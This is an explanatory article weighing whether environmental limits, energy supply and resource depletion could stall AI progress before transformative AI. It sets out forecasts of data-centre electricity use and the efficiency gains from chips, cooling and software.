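# Could climate change, resource depletion or ecological overshoot stall AI before transformative AI arrives?

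## What is the argument that environmental limits could stall AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since 2020, largely because developers have trained their systems with more and more computing power. Producing that power takes chips, electricity, metals, water and a great deal of money. These depend on a warming planet where people are depleting oil fields, ore deposits and forests. Some writers conclude that the supplies will fail before AI transforms the world. Others reply that the limits are too distant or too small to matter, or that AI companies will spend enough to get around them.

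Most predictions about AI extend a past trend, and a trend can continue only while its inputs do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for AI up to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In one of them, "Progress stalls", AI's abilities stay largely unchanged. Possible causes include poor access to computing or "other critical inputs", a drop in investment, and weak returns from larger training runs. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What is the probability AGI development will be slowed or stopped*, is more specific about energy. A user submitted it in July 2025, asking for the chance that declining net energy (what remains after subtracting the energy spent on getting energy) slows or stops artificial general intelligence, or AGI, before 2040. AGI means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.

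### What AI progress runs on

A language model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute, and researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single sums or multiplications. More compute has consistently produced better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, describes progress as "dominated by scale". The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. But chip performance per dollar has risen by only about 49% a year since 2023, so most of the growth has had to come from higher spending, and training costs are climbing 3.5-fold a year.

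Analysts measure the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest known AI data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

AI development depends on more than chips. The International Energy Agency's 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five of them now spend more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Some of the electrical equipment they buy depends on minerals from a handful of producers, notably China. The companies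 also need political consent, and communities near proposed data center sites have begun to push back.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists energy, land, water and rare earths as growing concerns, and says cost may become a major bottleneck if AI progress depends on scale alone. A shortage of any of these resources would matter less if better methods or AI's own contribution to research can produce much of the progress.

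Epoch AI expects funding to constrain AI's growth even without ecological limits. AI investment is near $1 trillion a year. Once the leading companies have absorbed the computing capacity that others now use, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if that investment more than doubled annually, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Yet Epoch AI foresees no "wall". Flat spending would still add chips to the stock for years, the chips would improve, and companies could keep training new models with their existing compute. Losing growth in an input therefore slows AI progress well before stopping it.

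### The terms, and how big things are

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. That is a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the changes that followed the industrial revolution were much larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

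A stall here means a halt or near-halt in AI progress lasting a decade or more. The OECD scenario compares this to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. A delay lasts a few years. The current shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, would count as a delay if it held up progress, since the IEA expects it to last at least through the end of 2027. A higher price is milder than a delay. In 2026 the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, and companies paid it and continued their work.

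Power is the rate at which something uses energy. One gigawatt used continuously for a year comes to 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. The largest AI data centres now approach one gigawatt, enough to supply roughly a million American homes. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

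By the IEA's count, data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. That is about one and a half times what the United Kingdom uses in a year, which is a little over 300 TWh. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports a higher count for 2025, 788 TWh, from the Energy Institute, a professional body.

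Electricity is only part of total energy use. Primary energy is energy as found in nature, such as coal, gas, sunlight or uranium, before anyone turns it into electricity or motion. The world's supply passed 600 exajoules (about 167,000 TWh) in 2025, and 86.2% of it came from fossil fuels. On the IEA's figure, data centres' electricity equals about 0.3% of that total, or somewhat more if one counts the fuel burned to generate it. The fossil fuel share overstates how much energy a cleaner system would have to replace because, as Evans and Nam point out, about two-thirds of primary energy escapes as waste heat.

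Ecological overshoot means using natural resources and waste sinks faster than ecosystems can renew them. Global Footprint Network's *Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Falls on July 30* (2026) puts the excess at 73%. By that date, people had used as much as ecosystems could regenerate in the whole year. Carbon emissions from fossil fuels make up 61% of humanity's ecological footprint. By the same accounts, humanity has been in overshoot since the early 1970s, which is nearly the whole history of the microprocessor. Overshoot describes how fast resources are being drawn down, but does not by itself show when any of them will run out.

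### Four premises

Writers who expect a stall seldom lay the argument out in steps. It needs four premises:

1. The world reaches an environmental limit. Some fuel, mineral or natural service stops growing or shrinks, or climate damage has the same effect.
2. This happens before transformative AI arrives.
3. The shortage reaches the factories that make chips, the data centres that house them, or the economy that pays for both.
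4. For a decade or more, AI companies can neither outbid other users for what is left nor find a substitute.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. There must be a limit, and it must take effect before transformative AI arrives. It must also restrict something AI needs, so a shortage of motor fuel would not be enough if chip factories and data centres kept running. AI companies must be unable to secure the scarce resource by outbidding other buyers. They must also be unable to find a substitute, since a search that took four years would delay AI but not stall it.

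The argument's first premise is hard to deny. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, state it in its simplest form: sustained growth in energy demand, at any rate, eventually exhausts every energy resource on Earth, including fusion fuel and sunlight. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the growth rate, and they suggest that AI could raise growth in electricity from 3% to 15% a year.

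People use about 19 terawatts of primary power on average, and the Earth intercepts roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 9,000 times as much. Demand growing at a yearly rate g increases by a factor of R in ln(R)/ln(1+g) years, so a 9,000-fold increase would take about 300 years at 3% and 65 years at 15%. (Applying 15% to all energy use is extreme, since data centres are such a small part of it.) Continued exponential growth must eventually reach a limit, but even at 15% it would reach this one some decades after 2040, the date in the Metaculus question. Anyone who predicts an earlier stop has to name a nearer limit, such as oil or copper, and defend the other three premises for that limit.

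The argument needs every premise to hold, so their probabilities also multiply. Suppose someone is 85% sure that a limit will bind, and gives each of the three later premises a 50% chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance of a stall is then 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a general economic collapse would raise some of them. With banks failing and ships idle, a shortage would almost certainly reach chip-making, and AI companies would have little money to outbid other buyers. If each of those two premises has a 90% chance, the chance of a stall rises to about 34%. But the 85% would then have to be the probability of a general collapse, and that is a much stronger claim than saying some limit will bind.

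### How the question arose

The idea that machines might improve themselves without end prompted the first discussions of limits. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each generation would build a more intelligent one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers grants that the laws of physics, or a finite supply of energy, would keep the process from continuing forever.

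In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, the researcher Anders Sandberg found no clear answer to how much energy an intelligence explosion would take. The needs would be modest if superintelligence came from smart insights, but they could be very large if it took something like a huge deep-learning project. The route developers have followed since 2020 looks much more like the huge project.

By 2017 the objection had taken an ecological form. The argument was that technology depends on a healthy biosphere, and that believers in a coming singularity, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, greatly underestimated both this dependence and how near the danger from carbon emissions and species loss was. On this view, people should not count on hypothetical advances in AI to rescue humanity from its ecological bottleneck. They should instead cultivate human ingenuity, which has a record of getting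 people out of trouble.

*The great energy descent (short version)* (CB, 2022), written by a software developer, is the fullest statement of the argument. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can. CB argued that fossil fuels will peak within decades and that renewables and nuclear power will struggle to replace them, because building them takes fossil fuels and finite metals, or because they have limited room to grow. Less energy would then mean a long recession. CB put the chance of an energy descent, a lasting fall in the energy available to society, above 85%, and the chance of a sudden collapse of all societies this century at 20%.

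CB argued that an energy descent would endanger AI through financial crises, which would dry up investment, and through long chip supply chains, which would become fragile. CB did not see the danger in AI's own energy use, which was a very small fraction of the world's total. The descent would not change much if AGI was likely within ten years, but it might prevent AGI if AGI took longer.

Critics in 2026 argued that the agenda of AI safety research, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, assumes working institutions, available energy and intact supply chains, and leaves out ore grades and weakening carbon sinks. The shift to clean energy and the AI build-out both need copper, lithium, cobalt and rare earths, and nobody has added up the two demands. The concern here is whether safeguards designed for a stable world would work in an unstable one, rather than whether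 AI would stall.

Some people would welcome a stall. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo reports the writer Michael Harvey's hope that limits to growth will hamstring the project of merging humans with machines. A reader, Kirsten Stade, replied that she had once hoped depletion might save people in this way, but that AI was moving too fast and the technology oligarchs would get "first dibs" on whatever energy remained. She was rejecting two premises of the argument, that limits will take hold before transformative AI arrives and that other users will outbid AI for scarce energy.

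### Three camps

A newcomer to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, complained that AI forecasts ignore energy, especially oil. The thread, *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, sorts opinion into three camps.

The energy-descent camp holds that when oil that takes little energy to produce runs out, civilisation will inevitably fall back to a pre-industrial standard of living. Data centres need power to run, and oil to mine, process and ship their materials. The newcomer wrote that people in this camp would say we should be learning to farm right now. They see the end of AI progress as one small part of a general decline.

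People who trust markets to handle scarcity see no need to worry. They note that predictions of peak oil have failed before, and that oil companies do not care how much energy it takes to extract a barrel. Economists argue that when the price of a resource rises, producers look for more of it and buyers find ways to use less. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, coal and gas plants replaced many oil-fired plants, and high oil prices funded new fields in Alaska and the North Sea.

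The transition camp accepts that oil may run short and thinks this could force people to simplify some parts of civilisation while they build renewables and nuclear power early. One commenter in the thread takes a similar but more hopeful view. Oil mainly powers vehicles and rarely generates electricity, the commenter observed, so coal and gas are the better comparison for data centres. Renewable flows exceed human energy use many times over, which makes the problem solvable in principle, but the commenter did not claim to know whether societies will handle the change skilfully enough.

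Another participant objected to how the views were sorted. The word "inevitably" excludes people who think a regression is likely, or merely a serious risk, and saying that something "may" happen commits the transition camp to almost nothing. The newcomer answered that these were the most dramatic and popular views. The three camps still differ clearly enough on AI. The energy-descent camp needs all four premises. The market camp denies that a limit will constrain AI, or expects buyers to find a substitute if one does. The transition camp accepts a limit on oil, but can still expect AI to be delayed or become more expensive without stalling.

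## How much energy does AI use, and how much would continued growth need?

AI uses very little of the world's energy, but its use is growing far faster than the supply. Its small share lowers the risk of a stall, because an industry with plenty of money can outbid other users in a shortage. The risk rises if AI's demand keeps nearly doubling every year, because its share would not stay small for long.

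### What AI uses now

All data centres together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, equivalent to a steady draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW). That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% during 2025, while total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

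AI accounts for a minority of data-centre electricity use. The IEA separately counts "AI-focused" data centres, which hold large numbers of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Electricity use at these sites rose by 50% in 2025. IEA (2026) projects that they will use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies that they used 150 TWh or slightly less in 2025. That 2025 figure is about 30% of data-centre electricity, 0.5% of all electricity and less than 0.1% of the world's primary energy. Even if all of it came from power plants that waste 60% of their fuel's energy, AI would account for about 0.2% of primary energy.

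Epoch AI's figure of about 30 GW for AI data centres at the end of 2025 is much larger because it measures capacity. Running 30 GW at full load for a year would take 263 TWh. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. But chips seldom run at their maximum, and buyers need weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. The stock also grew rapidly during the year, so the average was well below the December total. The two estimates are therefore compatible. AI sites drew something like 17 GW on average over 2025 and ended the year with hardware that could eventually draw 30 GW.

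Data centres use as much as 20–30% of the electricity in the states, cities and regions where they cluster, according to the IEA, which is much more than their share worldwide. A local grid can therefore run short of power for AI long before the world does.

### Training and everyday use

The electricity goes partly to developing models and partly to inference, or running finished models to answer requests. A model's final training run uses relatively little. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest models, for 72 days on a 27-megawatt (MW) cluster. The run used at most 47 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.01% of what data centres used in 2025. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), training the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

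Developers use far more computing power on experiments, dead ends and models they never release than on final training runs. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the computing power used for research and development.

The IEA says inference now uses more energy than training, but ordinary chat accounts for almost none of that energy. Google estimates that its median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI estimates 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. Even if each query used 1 watt-hour and there were 10 billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, the IEA calculates that they would use 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of data-centre electricity. No company that publishes per-query figures has said how it will divide its planned capacity among training, video, agents and other uses.

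AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps and call the model repeatedly, could use a great deal of energy. The IEA estimates that a moderate agentic task with a reasoning model takes about 50 watt-hours for the chips alone, a thousand times as much as a short text answer from a medium-sized model. Ten billion such tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Future demand therefore depends heavily on what people use AI for, as well as on how many people use it.

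Because of this division, a developer short of power could put training ahead of serving its customers, though it would lose revenue. In a 2024 analysis of the limits to larger training runs, Epoch AI assumed that a developer might devote up to 80% of its capacity to a large run at the start.

### The 2024 estimate of a 6 GW training run

That analysis also estimated how much power the largest training run of 2030 would need. It started from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips, each of which needed 1,700 watts once the supporting hardware and cooling were included, for a total of 27 MW. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a run in 2030 would be about 5,000 times larger. Three changes would keep power from growing as much:

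- Chips would do about four times as many calculations per unit of energy, if efficiency kept improving by 28% a year.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which take about half the energy to process.
- Training runs would last about three times as long.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives roughly 200, and 200 times 27 MW is between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6 GW.

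Only the first two changes save energy, because a longer run spreads the same energy over more days. The run would therefore use 5,000 ÷ 8 = 625 times as much energy as Llama's, or about 29 TWh. That is about five weeks of the United Kingdom's electricity use, but only 3% of what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030, so the hard part is delivering several gigawatts to one project at once.

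Epoch AI estimated that a single campus might supply a training run with 2 to 5 GW by 2030, and that a developer could get more power by spreading the run across several sites. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and could reach 90 GW by 2030, by its estimate. Non-AI services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, the range was 2 to 45 GW.

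The supply estimate now looks much too cautious. The world's AI chips reached 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, a large share of them in the United States, and Ostrovsky thinks US AI data centres alone could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade.

The estimate of the power needed has held up better. AI chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, by Epoch AI's later figures, which lowers the power required, but training compute has grown fivefold a year instead of fourfold, which raises it. Over six years, the run becomes about 15,600 (5⁶) times larger than Llama's and the savings rise from a factor of 24 to about 45, so the run would need a little over 9 GW. Ostrovsky expects about 10 GW if trends continue. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, forecast 1 to 2 GW for the largest runs by 2028 and 4 to 16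 GW by 2030, as S&P Global reported.

Data centres are growing quickly enough to make such runs plausible. In September 2024 the largest AI site, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. By May 2026 the record was about 760,000, according to Epoch AI, which expected a newer xAI site, Colossus 2, to reach 1.1 million in July. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It is now nearly 1 GW, and at that pace it would pass 6 GW in 2029. The pace may not last, since the first phase of a large Meta site, due in early 2028, will have 1.7 GW, somewhat below the trend.

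Individual companies have grown even faster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A 6 GW training run would have needed about three times OpenAI's total capacity at that point. OpenAI forecasts that its capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

### If the trend continued

The growth of the AI industry's power needs depends on how fast its total computing power grows and how fast its chips become more energy-efficient. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total computing power of all AI chips is growing at about the same pace, 2.6-fold in the latest year based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Each year, chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy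 as the year before. Power needs therefore grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4), doubling roughly every 14 months.

Computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, while its power capacity has grown 2.3 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.4, which matches the efficiency figure above.

Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, capacity after *t* years is

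30 GW × (2.5 ÷ 1.4)ᵗ

This gives about 545 GW at the end of 2030. Running that hardware at full load for a year would take 4,800 TWh. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, so AI would take 14% of that. By the end of 2035 the figure is 9,900 GW, or 87,000 TWh a year, which is three times the electricity and about half the primary energy that the world uses today.

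AI's demand would equal total world electricity use early in 2034 if the world's supply stayed at its 2025 level, or about six months later if supply grew by 3.6% a year, the rate the IEA forecasts to 2030. If the chips drew 60% of their rated power on average, that would delay the date by less than a year. If AI's demand grew more slowly, at 50% a year (the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites in 2025), it would not reach the world's total until 2038.

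The current growth rate cannot last until the mid-2030s, and a shortage of money would probably end it before a shortage of electricity did. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips. To stay on trend, companies would have to add about 240 GW in 2030 alone, at a cost of $10 trillion to $12 trillion. That is around a tenth of world output, whereas current AI investment, at about $1 trillion a year, is almost 1%. Investors would pay that much only if AI had already begun to transform the economy, and a stall after that point would come too late to prevent transformative AI.

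If the stock of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year until mid-2034, when the trend would reach its electricity limit, it would be about 2,600 times larger than at the end of 2025.

### Why forecasts for 2030 differ so much

The IEA's base case has all data centres using 950 TWh in 2030, far below the trend. That is an average of 108 GW, including 53 GW for AI-focused sites. Data centres would account for just under 10% of the growth in world electricity demand. The agency also models a "Lift-Off" case, in which companies adopt AI faster and suppliers resolve supply bottlenecks. In the 2025 version, data centres' electricity use tripled by 2030, but the agency now expects equipment shortages to keep Lift-Off closer to the base case for the next few years.

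The research firm SemiAnalysis expects much more. Its *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that annual additions of US data-centre capacity will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If additions grow by the same percentage each year, they will total about 235 GW over the five years. For comparison, US electricity generation averaged 477 GW in 2023.

An earlier extrapolation by RAND, a US policy research institute, put the world's AI data centres at 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030. The ITU cites these figures in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, alongside an estimate of about 21 GW for 2025. Epoch AI's later count for the end of 2025 was almost 50% higher than that estimate.

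Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares three forecasts of energy use by US data centres. The IEA's 2025 report forecasts 426 TWh in 2030, up from 183 TWh in 2024, while EPRI forecasts 383 to 793 TWh in 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecast extends only to 2028, when it projects 325 to 580 TWh.

Some of these forecasts are for capacity and others for energy, so the table converts them all. For the capacity forecasts, it gives a range of energy use from 60% load to full load. The 60% figure is the average load that Dominion, the largest electricity provider in northern Virginia, has reported for the data centres it serves.

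| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Power | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, AI-focused sites | World | 53 GW average | 465 TWh |
| IEA, base case | World, all data centres | 108 GW average | 950 TWh |
| RAND, cited by the ITU | World, AI only | up to 327 GW capacity | 1,700–2,900 TWh |
| Trend from 30 GW | World, AI only | 545 GW capacity | 2,900–4,800 TWh |
| EPRI, cited by Mytton | United States, all data centres | 44–91 GW average | 383–793 TWh |
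| Ostrovsky | United States, AI only | 100 GW capacity | 530–880 TWh |
| Ontiveros and colleagues | United States, capacity added 2026–2030 | 235 GW capacity | 1,240–2,060 TWh |

The difference between the SemiAnalysis and IEA forecasts is too large for utilisation to explain. Even at 60% load, the new American data centres in the SemiAnalysis forecast would use more electricity than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use.

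Much of the gap between forecasts comes from their methods. The IEA calculates electricity demand from industry projections of server shipments, in which the number of accelerators shipped each year grows only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. At that rate, companies would be adding around 20 GW of AI servers a year worldwide by 2030, excluding cooling. SemiAnalysis tracks individual buildings and forecasts demand for each chip model. It expects four times as much capacity to be added each year in the United States alone, though its figure includes cooling and non-AI servers. The trend line assumes that the growth of the past two years continues.

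EPRI's forecast starts from announced and existing construction projects, so it depends on how many of them developers complete. Announcements are a poor guide to what will be built. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA expects developers to build only a limited share of such projects. In 2022, Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data-centre energy use and found only two reliable sources. Mytton distrusts the highest forecasts because high costs give companies a strong reason to improve efficiency.

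The forecasters also disagree about bottlenecks. The IEA's base case assumes that shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections will slow growth. Analysts it cites estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Continuing the trend would require about 24 GW of new capacity in 2026 and 42 GW in 2027, including cooling, so it would exceed that limit in 2027. SemiAnalysis agrees that the US grid cannot keep up, but expects developers to generate power on their own sites instead.

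The IEA's projection is probably too low. If companies add around 20 GW of servers a year, they will have well over 100 GW of AI hardware by 2030, yet the agency expects AI-focused sites to draw only 53 GW on average. Some of the hardware will be in conventional data centres or retired, but the rest would have to run far below its rated power. The projected 2.2-fold rise in accelerator shipments over five years would also be a sharp slowdown for an industry whose output of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold every year. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The trend projection, however, is almost certainly too high, because continuing the trend would take a tenth of world output by 2030. The most likely outcome is between the two, perhaps near or below the RAND figure.

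Even in the low projection, AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use by 2030. If chips also keep getting 40% more efficient each year, the computing power these data centres can run will grow about 16-fold in five years. If the trend continued, it would grow nearly 100-fold. The slower growth could delay transformative AI by some years, but AI developers would still have about 75% more computing power each year.

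## How far can efficiency gains offset the growth in demand?

AI's computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, but more efficient chips hold the growth in its electricity needs to about 1.8-fold. Better buildings and software also save energy. If all these gains multiply, the energy needed for a task of fixed difficulty falls to about a quarter each year. AI's electricity use would then hold steady if its workload grew fourfold a year. On current trends the workload grows nearly sevenfold, because computing power grows 2.5-fold and software gets about 2.7 times as much out of it each year.

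### Chips

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that chip efficiency doubles about every two years. In the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), Spencer and Singh put the gain at 30–40% a year over the past decade and say it is gradually slowing. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule.

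A chip uses most of its energy to charge and discharge its transistors, which act as switches, and the wires between them. Smaller transistors need less charge and sit closer together, so the wires are shorter. Lower voltage helps even more, because the energy each charge takes is proportional to the square of the voltage. Chips designed for AI also save energy by sharing control circuits among many arithmetic units.

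Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give typical figures for modern chips of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules to read a single bit from main memory. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. So some of the most promising hardware changes shorten the distance data travels, by stacking memory on top of processors, or use less energy to move it, by sending it as light. Optical links between racks of AI servers are entering production, and Spencer and Singh expect optical links between individual chips from 2027 or 2028.

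Lower-precision numbers save energy on both arithmetic and data movement. A language model works almost as well with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, even though an 8-bit number can take only 256 values instead of 65,536. Halving the digits cuts the circuitry for multiplication to about a quarter, because long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. It also halves the energy needed to move each number. But developers can halve the digits only a few times. Some have already trained models with 4-bit numbers, and two more halvings would reach one bit.

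### Buildings

Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. The lowest possible PUE is 1, and a PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads use half a watt for every watt of computing.

The average site has a PUE of 1.52, according to the Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), an industry survey. Weighting sites by size lowers the average to 1.36, because large new facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or less. Google's average is 1.09.

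Data centres have little left to gain from cutting overhead such as cooling. The standard measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. If every data centre matched Google, the size-weighted average PUE would fall from 1.36 to 1.09 and electricity use would drop by 20%. With power needs growing 1.8-fold a year, growth would cancel that saving in less than five months. PUE also improves slowly, because a site's cooling design and location largely fix it when the site is built. Going from 1.6 to 1.2 over ten years, for example, would improve efficiency by about 3% a year.

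### Software

Software has improved faster than chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the main estimates. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. For image recognition, it halved every nine months. The price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

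The halving time for language models could be from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that in 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year.

Efficiency gains may also depend on developers continuing to build larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the main innovations in very small training runs and found that together they cut the compute needed only about eightfold, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold for a decade of progress. Much of the difference comes from scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more compute over its predecessor as training runs grow. For training runs of the size common in 2023, the switch to the transformer accounts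 for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on accounts for most of the rest. Software progress has therefore depended on a few discoveries that save more compute in larger training runs, and it could slow if a power shortage kept those runs from growing.

Several techniques save energy when a finished model answers requests:

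- Mixture of experts divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, but activates only about 22 billion at a time.
- Batching handles many users' requests together, so the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it many times.
- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.
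- Speculative decoding has a small model draft several words, which the large model then checks in one pass.

Google engineers say that mixture of experts can cut computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100, but the saving in electricity can be much smaller. In a benchmark that Spencer and Singh used, the Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters, took 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) per text reply, while a conventional model with 70 billion parameters took 0.05 Wh. The benchmark runs one request at a time, so the chips must hold all of Qwen's parameters in memory for a single user. A busy commercial service spreads the energy this takes over many users.

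### What a query costs

Google has published the most detailed measurement of a real AI service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power drawn by the machines that run Gemini, Google's AI assistant, including those kept idle for surges in demand. They added the building's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, enough to run a television for about nine seconds. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and overhead for 0.02 Wh each.

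Published figures for similar queries vary more than tenfold, partly because researchers count different things. An outside estimate from 2023 put a ChatGPT prompt at about 3 Wh. Google's figure would have been 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the AI chips in the company's most efficient data centres. The figure Google published leaves out training. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes around 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

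The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. But they calculated the median by ranking Google's models by average energy use per prompt, then taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Some of the fall could therefore come from routing ordinary prompts to a smaller model. The median is also a poor guide to total energy use, since a small number of very heavy prompts can use a large share of the energy.

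The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. That is much faster than the fourfold gain from chips, buildings and software at a fixed level of performance. Larger batches, busier machines and smaller models probably explain much of the difference. Fourfold is the safer guide to the next decade because some of these gains will run out. Machines, for example, cannot be in use more than 100% of the time.

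### Why total use still rises

People are giving AI much more demanding work. The table compares energy use per task. The figures from Spencer and Singh cover only the AI chips and come from benchmarks of openly available models, so they are a better guide to roughly how tasks compare than to the energy use of a commercial service.

| Task | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text reply, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 Wh | Spencer and Singh |
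| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Task by an agent, without reasoning | 1.1 Wh | Spencer and Singh |
| Text reply with reasoning, same 70-billion-parameter model | 7.6 Wh | Spencer and Singh |
| Task by an agent, with reasoning | 50 Wh | Spencer and Singh |

Reasoning multiplies the energy of a reply by about 150, because the model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Agents add to this, because each of their calls to the model includes the results of earlier ones. Long documents also take more energy. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a query with 75,000 words of input takes about 40 Wh. Generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text reply, depending on the video's length and resolution.

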